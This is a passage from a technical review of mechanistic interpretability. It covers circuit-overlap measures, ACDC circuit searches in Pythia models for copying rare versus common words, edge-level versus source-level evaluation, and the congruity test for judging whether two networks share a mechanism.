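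A real mechanism can occasionally fail the second condition. If a layer contains two signals that cancel, or if another site carries the same signal, copying the whole state may have no effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz partly allow for duplicated signals by also copying each site together with one other region of the same layer. They could still miss a duplicate that is in a different layer or spread over several regions.

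## Different circuits that carry out the same computation

Two circuits can also look different without describing different mechanisms. When several edges would do equally well, a search may keep a different one each time. So if a model's circuit for rare words shares few edges with its circuit for common words, the difference may come from the search rather than from how the model handles the two kinds of word.

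Researchers usually measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.37 share about 54% of their edges.

Early work on automatic circuit searches judged a new circuit by its overlap with one that researchers had built by hand. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) showed the limits of this measure by running GPT-2 small's circuits for nine tasks on one another's tasks. Node overlap correlated at 0.86 with faithfulness on the other task, but moderate overlap predicted little. For example, the circuits for naming a word's category (diamonds are gems) and a country's capital had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on categories. Overlap is the same in both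 directions, so it cannot capture this difference. It also counts every edge equally, although a single edge, such as the one from the embedding to the first MLP layer, can be crucial.

### Copying rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses 75 circuits to test whether different graphs mean different mechanisms. The task is literal sequence copying. Each prompt is a series of random words: five words, a target, ten distractors and then the same five words again. The model has to continue with the target.

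The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data. The most common word in a band is about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest. For each band, one condition used prompts with words from that band only. A fifth condition, the control, used words from all four bands, with common words chosen more often. The researchers used only lowercase words and matched word lengths across bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of the five Pythia models, with new words each time.

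In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also bigger. The share of edges that appeared under all five conditions fell from 65.5% in the smallest model to 15.4% in the largest, which makes larger models look more specialised.

However, repeated searches on the same band found circuits that differed almost as much. In the 1.4B model, only 21% to 27% of a band's edges appeared in all three of its circuits. Still, each circuit was about as accurate on the other two draws' test prompts as on its own.

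#### Moving edges between bands

The researchers call the edges found under all five conditions the universal core. The core alone kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. Adding all edges found under at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four models above 70M parameters. The heads that copy are concentrated in the core. In the 1.4B model, the core contains all 25 heads with the usual attention pattern of an induction head.

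The researchers then added each band's own edges to the core and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the other conditions.

| Pythia model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy gain, same band | Accuracy gain, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
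| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

The edges helped the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as they helped the band they came from. The researchers call this phantom specialization because the circuits look specialised but do not work that way.

They define band-specific edges as those found under only one condition. But the gains in the table equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, and elsewhere they attribute nearly all of that gap to edges that most conditions share. The test therefore seems to have added every edge outside the core, contrary to their description. If so, it compares whole circuits across bands, and the high transfer is less surprising. Their conclusion can still hold, because edges found under only one condition add almost no accuracy and so are unlikely to form a specialised mechanism.

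A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on the home band remains, and it is statistically significant in all five models. The researchers suspect that resample ablation causes it, because it disappears under zero ablation. That is reasonable evidence for the 160M model. But in the three largest models, zero ablation left gains of less than half a point on any band, so there was little to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, though not statistically significant. A slight specialisation is still possible.

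Scores also depended on the direction of transfer, which the averages don't show. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Rare words may also be harder for any pruned circuit to copy.

Transfer tests whether circuits are specialised by word frequency. Even perfect transfer would not show that two circuits share a mechanism, since XOR Systems 1 and 2 would pass the same test. The copying heads that the circuits share are better evidence of a common mechanism. The researchers accept that Pythia might have several independent routes for copying, and that only targeted ablation of several circuits could determine whether it does. If Pythia has several routes, some of the different graphs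 may describe different routes, each of which works for all words.

#### Swapping activations between bands

The researchers also replaced the residual stream at the last token with its value from a prompt in another band, then checked whether the model gave the other prompt's target. At the best layer, each of the four larger models did so at least 94% of the time. Success rates for swaps within a band differed by no more than 0.4 percentage points.

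This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it sounds, because the best layer was late in every model (layer 23 of 24 in the 410M model, for example), and by then the stream may already contain the answer. The result shows that the model represents its answer in a compatible way for rare and common words, but not whether the earlier steps are the same.

#### Two mechanisms known to differ

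Tests that cannot detect specialisation give little evidence that it is absent, so the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines which rule applies. Under one cue, the model has to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the last token. Under the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it memorised in training.

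Seven of the transformers learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged only the copying, and ablating the MLP layers there damaged only the memorised rule. These six therefore used different components for the two rules.

The same search and transfer tests separated the two mechanisms in all six. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211 on average, compared with 0.789 for repeated searches on one rule. Edges from one rule did not help on the other. When a circuit was tested on the wrong rule, its output favoured the correct one of the two rules' answers 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

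The two mechanisms in this control differ about as much as they can in a transformer, since one depends on attention and the other on MLP layers. The tests might still miss a subtler difference in a pretrained model.

The transfer test could also miss a small home-band advantage. The smallest it had an 80% chance of detecting was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. ACDC also makes one decision about each edge for all token positions, so it cannot show that a head works at different positions for different words. This is a realistic concern because S2 hacking arose from a restriction on positions. In a separate check, the positions where shared edges mattered differed slightly more between bands than between repeats. The study did not look for specialised features inside components.

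The researchers repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, with another 75 circuits. Transfer was between 94% and 99%, and only the 410M model had a statistically reliable home-band advantage, of 1.9 points. Circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models, circuits transferred better from common nouns to rare ones than from rare to common. The pattern in circuit size therefore seems specific to the copying task.

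### Keeping edges or keeping components

A circuit's score also depends on what the experimenter leaves intact. In edge-level evaluation, a component sends its real output only along the edges in the circuit, and all other edges carry substitute values. In source-level evaluation, any component with at least one outgoing edge in the circuit sends its real output along all its outgoing edges.

The difference can be large. The 1.4B model has 80,581 edges, or almost 200 for each component that sends output. If the circuit includes just one of a head's edges, source-level evaluation restores all of them.

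Source-level evaluation raised the accuracy of the 1.4B model's universal core by 85 percentage points, from about 12% to about 97%. Much of this gain could have come from restoring edges that the full circuit also contains, since the full circuit reached 88% at edge level. The last 9 points or so probably depended on edges that the search had removed. The full circuit could have gained at most 12 points from source-level evaluation.

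Source-level evaluation also cannot distinguish between two circuits that include the same components but connect them differently, because the experimenter runs the same network in both cases.

The researchers recommend treating a source-level score as an upper bound, but this may not hold in general, because restored edges can also carry signals that count against the right answer. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit scored higher when they ablated edges than when they ablated whole heads. A source-level test is fair if the claim is only that certain heads matter, but a claim about how those heads communicate needs an edge-level test.

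### When two mechanisms count as the same

Comparing lists of edges requires two circuits from the same model or from models with matching parts. Sun and Toneva propose a criterion that works across models. They use "interpretation" for an algorithm described at a chosen level of detail, and "implementation" for any network that the interpretation correctly describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if and only if all their implementations are equivalent, so each interpretation also describes any network that the other describes.

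To allow for degrees, they define the distance between interpretations $A_1$ and $A_2$ as the distance between their sets of implementations:

$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1, A_2) = d_H\big(\text{Impl}(A_1),\, \text{Impl}(A_2)\big)$$

Here $d_H$ is the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from an implementation in either set to the nearest implementation in the other.

Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, and for most models nobody knows the algorithm. Sun and Toneva therefore use a test called congruity, which needs only samples:

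1. Make two variants of each model by changing components that do not affect the behaviour. These count as implementations of the model's unknown algorithm.
2. Run all the variants on the same inputs and record their hidden activations.
3. Measure how well a linear map can predict one variant's activations from another's, in both directions.
4. Check whether a variant is closer to its sibling from the same model than to a variant of the other model.
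5. Repeat many times, starting from each model in turn.

If both models use the same algorithm, the sibling should be closer about half the time. If $p$ is the share of comparisons in which it is closer, the score is

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - |2p - 1|$$

This is 1 when the activations cannot tell the models apart and 0 when the sibling always wins.

#### What they found

The 600 transformers that check for permutations provided a test with known answers. Congruity was high between networks built from the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, meaning the sibling was closer about 79% of the time, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The test therefore detected that the sorting algorithms share a step, although its definition does not involve sorting.

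Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes on IOI. Earlier studies had found that the Pythia models share a circuit that differs from GPT-2's. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but models in a family also share their training data and much of their design, which might make their activations similar even if their mechanisms were not. A family whose members are known to solve IOI in different ways would be a better test.

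They also compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it labels words by part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 for tokens in general, and significantly higher for closing brackets and for punctuation that ends a sentence. A score of 0.48 is hard to interpret for two such different tasks, especially as both involve the same model.

The first step of the procedure also has a weakness. Because of self-repair, ablating a component can change the mechanism while leaving the output almost unchanged, and the variant would then no longer implement the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva avoided this on IOI by ablating only heads outside the known circuits, but the circuits of an unstudied model would not be known.

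### Three hard cases

**Permuted neurons.** If someone reorders the neurons in a hidden layer and reorders the weights to match, a comparison by neuron number might find no overlap, yet nearly everyone would say that the network works as before. The two versions also match under congruity, because reordering is a linear map. The answer is less clear if someone halves every activation in the layer and doubles the weights that read it. The formal definition of similarity excludes maps that enlarge a vector, so the halved network counts as different, even though every later value is unchanged.

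In one network, a single head adds 2 to the logit difference. In another, two heads read the same information and add 1 each. An interpretation with a single variable for "the name to copy" describes both networks, since it can map a group of heads to one variable. If each head is its own variable, the two networks differ, because ablating one head lowers the logit difference by 2 in the first network and by 1 in the second. If the second of the two heads were a backup, ablating the first might not change the logit difference.

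**The same steps at different layers.** The similarity measure pools the activations of all layers, so it does not distinguish a network that sorts its list in layer 2 from one that sorts it in layer 5. The permutation transformers had two to six layers and two to eight heads, and those with the same algorithm still matched. An engineer who planned to edit layer 3 would still need to find out which layer did the sorting.

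The Pythia models are a real example of this last case. They reached their final prediction at 78% to 90% of their depth for rare words, and at 61% to 72% for common ones. The full models show the same difference, so the circuit search did not cause it. The models may well use the same sequence of steps for both kinds of word, which would count as one mechanism unless the definition of a mechanism includes the depth at which each step happens.

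### How the level of description decides

Sun and Toneva prove that if we call two networks equivalent whenever some description fits both, instead of choosing a level of description, then any two networks with the same outputs are equivalent. The simplest description has only an input and an output, and Systems 1 and 2 are identical at that level.

Requiring more detail does not help if the choice of description is otherwise free. A third network could run Systems 1 and 2 side by side and average their outputs, and each system would then correctly describe part of it. If two circuits each have one variable that does not affect their output, a one-to-one translation exists between all their states, because a single real number can encode any finite list of real numbers. The unused variable in one circuit can therefore store everything the other computes. Such a translation satisfies the formal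 conditions but does not explain how either circuit works, much like the unrestricted maps that Sutter and colleagues studied.

A researcher therefore has to fix the level before asking whether two mechanisms are the same. The choice also affects how much similar activations can prove. Let $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ be the greatest distances between two implementations of $A_1$ and of $A_2$, and let $d_{\text{repr}}$ be the error of the best linear maps between the two models' activations. Sun and Toneva show that

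$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1, A_2) \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + \text{error terms}$$

The implementations of a vague interpretation vary widely, so $\kappa$ is large. Even a perfect match between activations then guarantees little about whether the interpretations are equivalent.

Researchers may set the level at which they compare mechanisms without noticing. In a congruity test, they set it in the first step, when they decide which changes count as harmless. If moving a computation to another layer counts as harmless, the test will ignore layers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* works with edges between whole components, pooled over token positions, and mostly judges sameness by accuracy. At that level, there is fairly good evidence that Pythia copies rare and common words in the same way. A study of individual positions or features could find two mechanisms in the same models without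 contradicting that result.
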